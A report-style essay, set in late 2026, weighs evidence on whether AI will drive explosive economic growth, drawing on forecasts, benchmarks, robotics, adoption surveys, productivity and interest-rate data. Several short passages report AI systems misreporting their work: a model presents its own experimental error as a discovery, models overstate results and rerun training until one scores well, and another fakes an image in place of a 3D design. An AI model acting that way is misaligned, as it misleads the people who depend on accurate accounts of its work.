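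A few years ago, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about one half, according to Karger and colleagues, if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. The overall chance is therefore lower than one half, and the chance by 2055 is lower still. But tenfold consumption needs growth of only 8% a year, so it is more likely than explosive growth.

### What did AI researchers expect?

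In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, AI researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every task and every occupation were a puzzling 69 years apart. Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. Forecasts that can shift this much in a year are too unstable to rely on heavily, and the 2023 survey is now mostly of historical interest.

A newer wave of the survey went out in December 2024 to more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years before the median forecast, and that it had solved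 hundreds of other important open problems by October.

### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating growth?

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Todd expected faster progress than most, but still far too little. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

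In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a forecasting tournament about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their predictions with events up to mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, every group's median forecast was between three and four hours. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April, when the survey opened.

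The same people have underestimated AI revenue as well as test scores, which is some evidence that they are also underestimating economic growth. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion in July. But the $10 billion difference is about 0.03% of US output, so a forecaster could make many such errors without getting GDP noticeably wrong. Todd says most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

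A test score can also change much faster than an economy. One new model can raise a benchmark score from 10% to 50% overnight, because the benchmark measures only that model, but the model adds little to GDP until people start using it.

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the AI forecasters with the best records earned them by extending technical trends that sounded like science fiction. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, the predictions about chatbots, agents and the cost of training held up well, but most of those about politics and culture did not. How fast AI spreads through an economy depends on laws, managers and voters, so predicting it is more like predicting politics and culture than extending a technical trend.

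In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists forecast 3.5% growth for 2050 if the rapid AI scenario occurs. If forecasters have underestimated AI so badly that this scenario is certain, the economists' overall forecast should be 3.5% as well. Growth would turn out much higher only if the economists were also wrong about how such AI would affect the economy, and benchmark scores provide no evidence on that. Nobody has yet been able to check the accuracy of a forecast that assumes rapid AI progress, because the economy it describes has never existed.

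People also seem reluctant to change their economic forecasts when they change their minds about AI. The institute's separate expert panel, surveyed in February 2026, thought the rapid scenario more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but forecast almost the same growth. The economists who thought rapid progress more likely forecast only slightly higher growth than the other economists did. Economists may have thought it through and concluded that bottlenecks will keep limiting growth, or they may treat 2.5% as the safe answer and adjust it very little. Their forecasts for income and output don't match, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

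So the record on AI progress is a good reason to raise the odds of the rapid scenario well above 14%, but only a weak reason to raise the growth forecast within that scenario. Economic theory gives better reasons to raise that forecast.

### Who forecasts, and what do they stand to gain?

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts to take a survey, and about 3% completed it. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. People willing to spend that long on it are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, which may raise the forecasts. Researchers at the leading AI companies may be too busy to reply, which could lower them. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two belonged to the group of famous economists the team had tried to recruit. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results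 little, but people who didn't reply may still hold different views from those who did.

Respondents won prizes for the best written explanations, not for accuracy, because nobody can check a forecast for 2050 before then. An economist who wrongly forecasts 15% will look more foolish than one who wrongly forecasts 2.5%, because few if any others will have made the same mistake.

People who expect fast change have incentives too. The head of an AI company needs investors to believe that its products will transform the economy. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause in AI development, and forecasts of rapid progress make a pause seem more urgent. These incentives don't make either of them wrong. In Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts of AI abilities were among the more accurate, and he estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. But those forecasts were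 about AI and its revenue, and no one has a comparable record of forecasting double-digit economic growth.

Moll has bet money that US output per person won't jump by 15% in any year through 2033. This shows that he believes what he writes, but it reveals less about what he expects in the longer run. He would win if growth stayed at 2% through 2033 and exploded in 2034. He would also win if output per person grew by 14% a year from 2027 to 2033, which would make Americans two and a half times as rich.

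The odds people accept in such bets are also a poor guide to their beliefs. Someone who bets on explosive growth wins only if it happens, when he will probably be much richer anyway. If he expects to be three times as rich in that case, and an extra dollar would be worth a third as much to him, he should demand odds of three to one even on an outcome he considers 50% likely. Believers in explosive growth may therefore turn down a sceptic's even-money bet without sharing his doubts.

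## What do AI abilities, robots and adoption show so far?

By late 2026 AI could prove famous theorems and rewrite very large programs, yet it still failed at ordinary office tasks. Robots were much further behind. The available surveys found that workers used AI during only a small share of their working hours.

### Desk work

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes using AI to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. The AI rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and included a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

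The same generation of models could not do the everyday work of a small research group. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would set for a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

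*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in the November round, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

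In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. Someone who knew the subject would have caught the mistake quickly, but Epoch still needed such a person to check the work.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task understates what AI can do. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. If tasks are removed once AI can do them, AI will always fail at the ones that remain. Epoch's staff also do unusually difficult desk work, so the result is weak evidence about data entry or routine correspondence.

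A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI can do 82% of the work, either. If a task has ten requirements and AI independently meets each one 90% of the time, it gets the whole task right only about 35% of the time. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports a similar gap on 36 sales tasks from the software company Rox, where most leading models averaged 85–91% but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks.

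AI saves time even when it does only part of a job, but checking its work limits the gain. If AI does 90% of a job and checking takes 30% of the time the whole job used to take, a person spends 40% of the original time on checking and the remaining work, which makes them two and a half times as productive. If AI becomes reliable enough that nobody has to check its work, they become ten times as productive. The last improvements in reliability can therefore matter more to the economy than all the earlier ones.

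### Why checkable tasks advance faster

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A computer can check huge numbers of proofs or programs this way at little cost, but nobody can check a million research plans, and it may take a year to find out whether a single plan was any good.

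Checking also helps after training. If a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and a proof checker can identify it. Without a checker, someone would have to read all 500 attempts to find about five correct proofs. The rewrite of Bun could be checked in a similar way, by comparing what the new program did with what the old one did.

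METR's recent tests fit this explanation. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, and the length of the tasks that the best models could complete had been doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some abilities remained exponential, but METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

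AI is also getting better at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and jewellery designs. Human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects in which AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. If the odds of success rose by the same factor again, AI would match or beat the professional in 58% of projects. Two results are too few to establish a trend, but a rise this large is strong evidence that AI can improve even where a computer can't check the answer.

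The same test shows why developers can't just leave the grading to AI. An automated judge accepted 18.8% of the projects by one model, Claude Opus 4.8, while human judges accepted 8.3%. Another model used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to design in 3D. A judge has to open the design file and look around in it to notice this, which AI still does poorly.

How long a project takes a person also turned out to be a bad guide to whether AI can do it, because AI succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. It can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it can't reliably transcribe music. METR's doubling time therefore applies to software and similar work, and one can't use it to calculate when AI will be able to do every desk job.

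General indexes of AI ability also don't show how much work AI could automate. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and its best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level, yet the two models were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. The index can show whether progress is speeding up, but nobody knows what score would correspond to automating half of all office work.

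### Can AI do AI research?

Whether AI can improve itself affects how soon it could automate the rest of the economy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch, describes a test in which two models had to invent a new way of improving an already trained AI. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

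GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch adjusted for its method being slower. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models had the human method in their training data and still failed to match it fully, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

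Epoch compared the models with a published success that most human teams with the same chips and assignment would probably not have matched either, so its result doesn't mean that AI is 15% as good as a human researcher. The test also covers just one invention. However, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues found something similar with two unpublished research questions. AI agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most tests of automated research cover only narrow tasks with checkable answers.

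AI can still speed up research a lot when people choose the direction. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, each using one of two AI models assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up from a better model alone, though on a task where results are easy to measure by timing the program.

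METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times based on benchmark scores, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

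Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, less than outsiders had typically estimated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million a year from now.

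A shortage of new data centres would therefore slow AI less than it would if progress came mainly from bigger training runs. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Physical work

Robots already do much of the work in factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025* counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024. Most repeat a few programmed movements in a place that engineers have arranged for them. A robot that welds car doors can't fix a leaking pipe, so the number of industrial robots doesn't measure how close we are to general-purpose robots.

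Humanoid robots are the best-known attempt at a general-purpose machine. In one of the longest factory trials, a robot from the company Figure picked up metal parts and placed them for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025), Figure reports that the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, spread across 11 months. A full-time employee would have worked about 1,700 hours in that time.

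Figure's target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly. At 72 parts an hour, a robot that placed exactly 99% correctly would make a mistake about every 80 minutes. A factory can tolerate that if a technician is nearby. A robot that drops something that often is of little use in a home with nobody around to help, and one that lifts patients would have to be far more reliable still.

Robots also cost more per hour when they are used less. The $100,000 humanoid robot that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would cost about $5 an hour, including running costs, if it worked almost around the clock for five years. If it worked only as many hours a year as Figure's robot did, the purchase price alone would come to about $15 an hour, and time spent on supervision and repairs would add to that. A robot that would be cheaper than an American worker if it ran almost nonstop can therefore end up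 costing more per hour.

Household chores are harder, because every kitchen is different. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained software to control a simulated robot in 50 household tasks. Larchenko and colleagues' winning entry, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. A real robot would also have to cope with worn joints and slippery dishes.

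Robotaxis show that machines can do a difficult physical job very well after enough work on that one job. Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. By February 2026, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

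Driving also shows how long the last stage of automation can take. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and 17 years later its robotaxis still served only some cities. Americans together drive 56.7 million miles in under ten minutes. Unusual situations also remain a problem. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because they sent more requests for help than its remote staff could answer quickly. The crash statistics don't measure how many people work to keep the cars running.

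Newer robots may not need 17 years for each job, because developers now train them on many tasks at once, much as they train language models. But language models learned from text people had already written, and nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel when they fold a shirt or tighten a screw. Companies have to collect that data with robots or produce it in simulations. Most of the results above are about a year old, and robots have probably improved since, but they would have to improve enormously to do most physical work.

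Manufacturers would also have to build enough robots. The market researcher Omdia estimated that they shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Suppose that half of the 165 million American workers do mainly physical work, and that replacing each of them takes one robot. If production doubled every year and every robot went to the United States, manufacturers would have built enough after about 13 years. If production grew by 50% a year, it would take about 20 years. Production could therefore grow fast enough to supply these robots by 2055 even if good general-purpose robots arrived only in the early 2030s, but there would be little time to spare if they arrived in the 2040s.

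### Use at work

Statistical offices usually ask whether a firm uses AI at all. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used it in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share among large firms was 55%. In the US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. The figure had been about 10% when the survey asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. The Census Bureau had recently broadened the question to cover any part of the business, so most of the apparent jump came from the change in wording.

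None of this measures how much work AI does. A firm of 100 people counts as a user even if only one employee uses a chatbot, for one of the firm's 4,000 weekly working hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming come closer in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) by asking American workers how many hours they use generative AI and how much time it saves them.

| What the survey counts | Result |
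|---|---|
| EU firms that use AI at all | 20% (2025) |
| US firms that use AI in any part of the business | about 18% (end of 2025) |
| US working hours in which people use generative AI | 5.7% (August 2025) |
| US working hours that generative AI saves | 1.6% (August 2025) |

The last row is the best available guide to the share of work that AI does, but it depends on workers' guesses and leaves out AI agents that work without anyone watching. These agents have become much more common since August 2025, so the true share in late 2026 is surely higher than the row shows, perhaps by a lot.

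In the nine months before August 2025, the share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7%. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 62%, the economists' rapid-scenario forecast for 2050, in early 2031. Growth will probably slow well before then, because many people work with their hands and rarely use a computer.

Usage records from AI companies can easily make AI use look more widespread than it is. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that for 49% of occupations, people had used its AI for at least a quarter of the tasks. An occupation counts even if only a few of its workers have tried this, so the figure doesn't mean that AI does a quarter of the work in half of all jobs.

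Sales give another rough measure of how much work AI does. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, about 0.6% of what American workers earn. But AI often costs far less than a person would for the same work, so its share of the work could be several times larger. For example, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind one of its AI agents in about three and a half months. One engineer, who did most of the work with AI, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

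Software firms can adopt AI this quickly because they already have tests that catch many of its mistakes. Other firms may not discover mistakes until much later. *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* (Revell, 2026) reports that Ford rehired about 300 experienced engineers after its AI tools failed to fix quality problems. The company then came top in a survey of new-car quality for the first time in years. One company's experience can't show how common such reversals are, but it does show that a firm can use AI and still need the people it was meant to replace.

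AI is also getting better at using the software that offices already have, which makes it easier to adopt. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If an AI can use a firm's old accounting program, the firm doesn't have to replace the program first. But a firm that wants the AI to handle its accounts unsupervised would need a success rate far above 72.6%.

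Physical ability is the furthest from what full automation would need. No robot on the market can yet do everything a plumber or a care assistant does. Firms also use AI for much less desk work than it could already do, but they could change that within a few years without building anything in their own offices.

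## What do economic statistics and markets show so far?

American output per hour is growing at about its average pace since 1947, so AI has not yet caused anything like explosive growth. But workers now receive the smallest share of business output on record, and five technology companies expect to invest about $755 billion this year, much of it in AI data centres. Economists disagree about whether these are early signs of a much bigger change.

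### Six tests for very fast growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed six tests for whether growth is about to take off. He defines "singularity" as the time when growth passes 20% a year.

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which means computers and software. Labour barely grows, while computers keep getting better. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, firms buy so many more computers as they get cheaper that capital's share of income rises. Output then depends increasingly on computers, which can multiply much faster than workers, so growth speeds up. In one simulation, where the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10% more effective every year, growth rises sharply after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when capital earns about 80% of all income.

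| Test | Why it would be a sign | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Cheap machines can make up for a shortage of workers | Unclear, since it is close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | Machines add output without adding working hours | No: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Rising capital share | Income moves from workers to owners of machines | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
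| Capital growing ever faster than output | Machines multiply | No: capital fell slowly relative to output |
| Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | Computers and software displace other equipment | Yes, but slowly |
| Hidden productivity gains | If computers were better than the statistics show, industries that use them would make unexplained gains | No |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line. At that pace, capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, and information capital would need more than a century to dominate. In newer data, capital earns about 47% of income in American business, and at Nordhaus's pace it would reach 80% in the mid-2090s. These projections depend on machines continuing to take over work as slowly as they did between 2000 and 2015, and AI could change that.

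### A monthly version of the tests

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Transformation Tracker* combines three of Nordhaus's tests with others, for a total of 12 indicators that the lab updates monthly. On 1 July 2026, the indicators showed no decisive evidence of a transformation.

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
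| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software's share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of TFP, of output per hour and of energy use; capital's share of the price of electronics; capital's share in the industry where it is highest |

The lab first measures how each indicator behaved up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates thousands of ways the indicator could have moved since, if it had only fluctuated around its 2010 level. If the actual average over the past year is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, the lab calls the evidence strong. If it is higher than 80% to 95% of them, the evidence counts as mild, and an average in the bottom fifth counts as evidence against a transformation.

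An indicator that only fluctuates around its 2010 level has a 20% chance of landing in the mild or strong category, so two or three of the 12 would do so by luck. Six did, but both of the strong indicators have continued a rise that began long before modern AI, and software counts towards several indicators at once. The lab deliberately chose the 2010 baseline so that a continuing trend would count as evidence. This makes the tracker better at showing how far the economy has moved towards automation than at showing whether AI has sped up that move.

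The electronics indicator is the most useful for judging whether machines are starting to make more machines. Part of the price of a server pays the manufacturer's staff, and another part goes to a chip company, which pays its own staff and buys equipment. The lab traces these payments down the supply chain to see what share of the price ends up with owners of capital. If machines could build servers without people, that share would approach 100%. So far it is flat or falling slightly.

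The lab left out Nordhaus's test of whether capital grows faster than output, because an economy could either pass or fail it as growth accelerated. Growth is fastest when machines are cheap compared with what they produce, and capital could then fall relative to output.

### Would the tests turn positive in time?

Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year, and the effect doubles every year. Three years from now AI would add 0.8 points, and economists could easily mistake the result for an ordinary good year. Four years after that it would add 12.8 points. Economists would get a few years' warning from the statistics at best, and less if the authorities took a year to publish reliable figures.

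Statistics that show no unusual change are therefore good evidence against explosive growth in the next two or three years, but very weak evidence about the 2040s, because the figures in 2026 would look much the same whether full automation was 15 or 150 years away.

In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one participant objects that the paper relies on a small amount of fairly recent data. But because periods of acceleration tend to cluster, the same participant takes the slow growth of recent decades as a reason to add at least 20 to 40 years to dates projected from the very long-run acceleration of growth. This adjustment is reasonable for someone who relies on long-run history alone, but it matters less for someone who expects machines to take over most tasks soon, because that would be a new cause of growth.

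Some indicators should move before output does. Companies have to build data centres before they can sell what the centres produce, and investors can react to a boom before it starts. But these early signs depend on people's expectations, which can be wrong.

### Has productivity taken off?

The latest official figures come from Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which covers American business outside farming.

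| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. A single quarter means little, however, and the first estimate for this one was 3.6%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts GDP growth that quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the previous one. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites estimates that GDP growth has since slowed to 2.9%.

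Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in February 2026 that a productivity take-off had begun. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He pointed out that output kept growing in 2025 even though revised figures cut that year's job gains from 584,000 to 181,000. He argues that firms first spend years buying equipment and reorganising, which hides the early gains, and then start to benefit, a pattern economists call the J-curve.

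The official estimate for 2025 was lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put average productivity growth at 2.2%, and FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) gives a revised figure of 2.1%. The choice of period probably explains part of the gap, since growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5% after the same revision. A bigger problem for Brynjolfsson is that productivity growth slowed in 2025, the year he thinks it took off. The CME Group reports growth of 3.0% in 2024.

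His comparison also uses an unusually weak decade as its baseline. Growth of 2.7% is nearly double that decade's average but only half a percentage point above the average since 1947.

AI may still have contributed. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, generative AI was saving 1.6% of working hours by August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. If workers had used all of that time to produce more, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is roughly half of the gap between 2.7% and 1.4%, and it is probably an overestimate, because people can use saved time for longer breaks.

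Other causes could explain the rest. Some firms hired too many people after the pandemic and then cut back, which temporarily raises output per hour because fewer staff handle the same business. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Ma, accepts this explanation for the earlier job cuts in the computing and communications industries. But the cuts continued while those industries boomed, and he concludes that AI is now making a large contribution. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in profit margins outside the largest technology companies.

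Building AI also adds to GDP, whether or not anyone finds AI useful. A new data centre counts during construction, even if it later stands empty. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports first estimates that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in computers at 37.4%. The effect on growth is smaller than these rates suggest, because the US imports many of the chips. If a company imports a $30,000 chip, investment and imports both rise by $30,000 and GDP stays the same.

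Brynjolfsson wanted to see several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. Since then, productivity growth has stayed above its pre-pandemic rate but has not clearly sped up, and manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1% over the past year. AI has probably helped desk work somewhat. Even if 2.7% growth lasted for thirty years, output per hour would rise only 2.2-fold, so a tenfold rise in consumption in that time would require much faster growth than these data show.

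### Why is labour's share at a record low?

Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a measure for the whole economy, which counts employees' pay and benefits but not self-employment income. By that measure, 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of American income.

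The labor share fell because hourly pay and benefits rose by only 0.7% after inflation over the past year, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. One would expect this if machines were replacing workers, but the share has been falling since about 2000, and a series that has been falling for that long will often reach new lows.

Part of the recent fall could come from the AI boom without any worker losing a job to AI. When data-centre companies compete for scarce chips, chip makers can charge far more than their production costs, and most of the difference goes to their shareholders. A fall caused by scarce chips would reverse once chips became plentiful, unlike one caused by automation, which would continue.

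### Are people losing jobs to AI?

The best-known evidence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to follow employment by age and occupation. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, declined by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the most exposed ones would have fallen by about 4%.

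It makes sense that AI would affect beginners first, because a junior programmer mostly does small, well-described tasks, which AI does well, while a senior one also knows why the company built its software as it did. But higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic technology boom also hurt hiring in these occupations. The study compares workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of problems that hit a whole company equally. It can't fully rule out that struggling companies cut junior programmers before junior accountants for reasons other than AI.

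By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Both results can be true, because an average over all workers can hide losses among the youngest, and a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. The Danish survey also covers 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much work by themselves.

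Davis (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, finds that American wages have held up well in AI-exposed occupations that reward experience. This fits the idea that AI replaces what beginners learn from textbooks and makes the knowledge of experienced staff more valuable. But firms that hire no beginners could later run out of experienced people.

Call centres are a good place to look for larger effects, since chatbots can do much of the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) finds that employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries in the study, half of the workers who leave find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. If call-centre employment kept falling at the same rate,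 it would take about 35 years to halve. That is slow for a job that should be among the easiest for AI to do, though the decline could speed up.

None of these studies shows a fall in total employment. If workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations made up 3% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by 0.4%. Full automation requires a fall in human work more than 200 times as large.

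### What can interest rates reveal?

Someone who earns $50,000 and expects to earn $500,000 in thirty years has little reason to save. An extra dollar is worth much more to her now than it will be when she is rich, so she would rather borrow. If most people expected their incomes to grow this much, many would want to borrow and few would lend, so interest rates would have to rise until enough people were willing to save. Companies borrowing to buy profitable machines would push rates up further.

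Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this argument to infer from real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. They add that people who expected AI to kill everyone would also save less, so high rates alone couldn't show which outcome investors expected. A standard formula for the real interest rate is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption

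where θ is the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value to someone who becomes 1% richer. With impatience of 2% a year and θ equal to 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of about 4%, and growth of 8% gives one of about 10%. If investors were sure of tenfold consumption in thirty years, real rates should be far higher than they are.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites a yield of 2.7% on thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds in May 2026. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described the ten-year real rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range, and rated it as mild evidence. The lab had rated it as neutral in *The Takeoff Tracker*, an earlier version of the same project.

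Investors are not certain of a boom, but rates would not change much even if they thought one quite likely. The table applies the formula to thirty-year bonds, assuming investors see some chance that consumption will rise tenfold and otherwise expect it to grow by 2% a year.

| Chance of tenfold consumption in 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 25% | 0.8 points |
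| 50% | 1.8 points |
| 100% | 6.1 points |

A 10% chance of a boom has so little effect because the bond pays the same amount whether or not the boom happens, and investors need the money most if it doesn't. With no chance of a boom, the formula gives a rate of 4%, while the actual rate is 2.7%. That error of 1.3 percentage points is larger than the whole effect of a 25% chance of tenfold consumption.

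Government borrowing, central banks and many other factors also move interest rates. Faster growth would make it easier for governments to repay their debts, which makes their bonds safer. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could hide 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in American rates. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down. The ten-year rate is also a poor measure of longer-term expectations, since someone who expects slow growth until 2040 and a boom afterwards has no reason to demand a higher return on a bond that matures in 2036.

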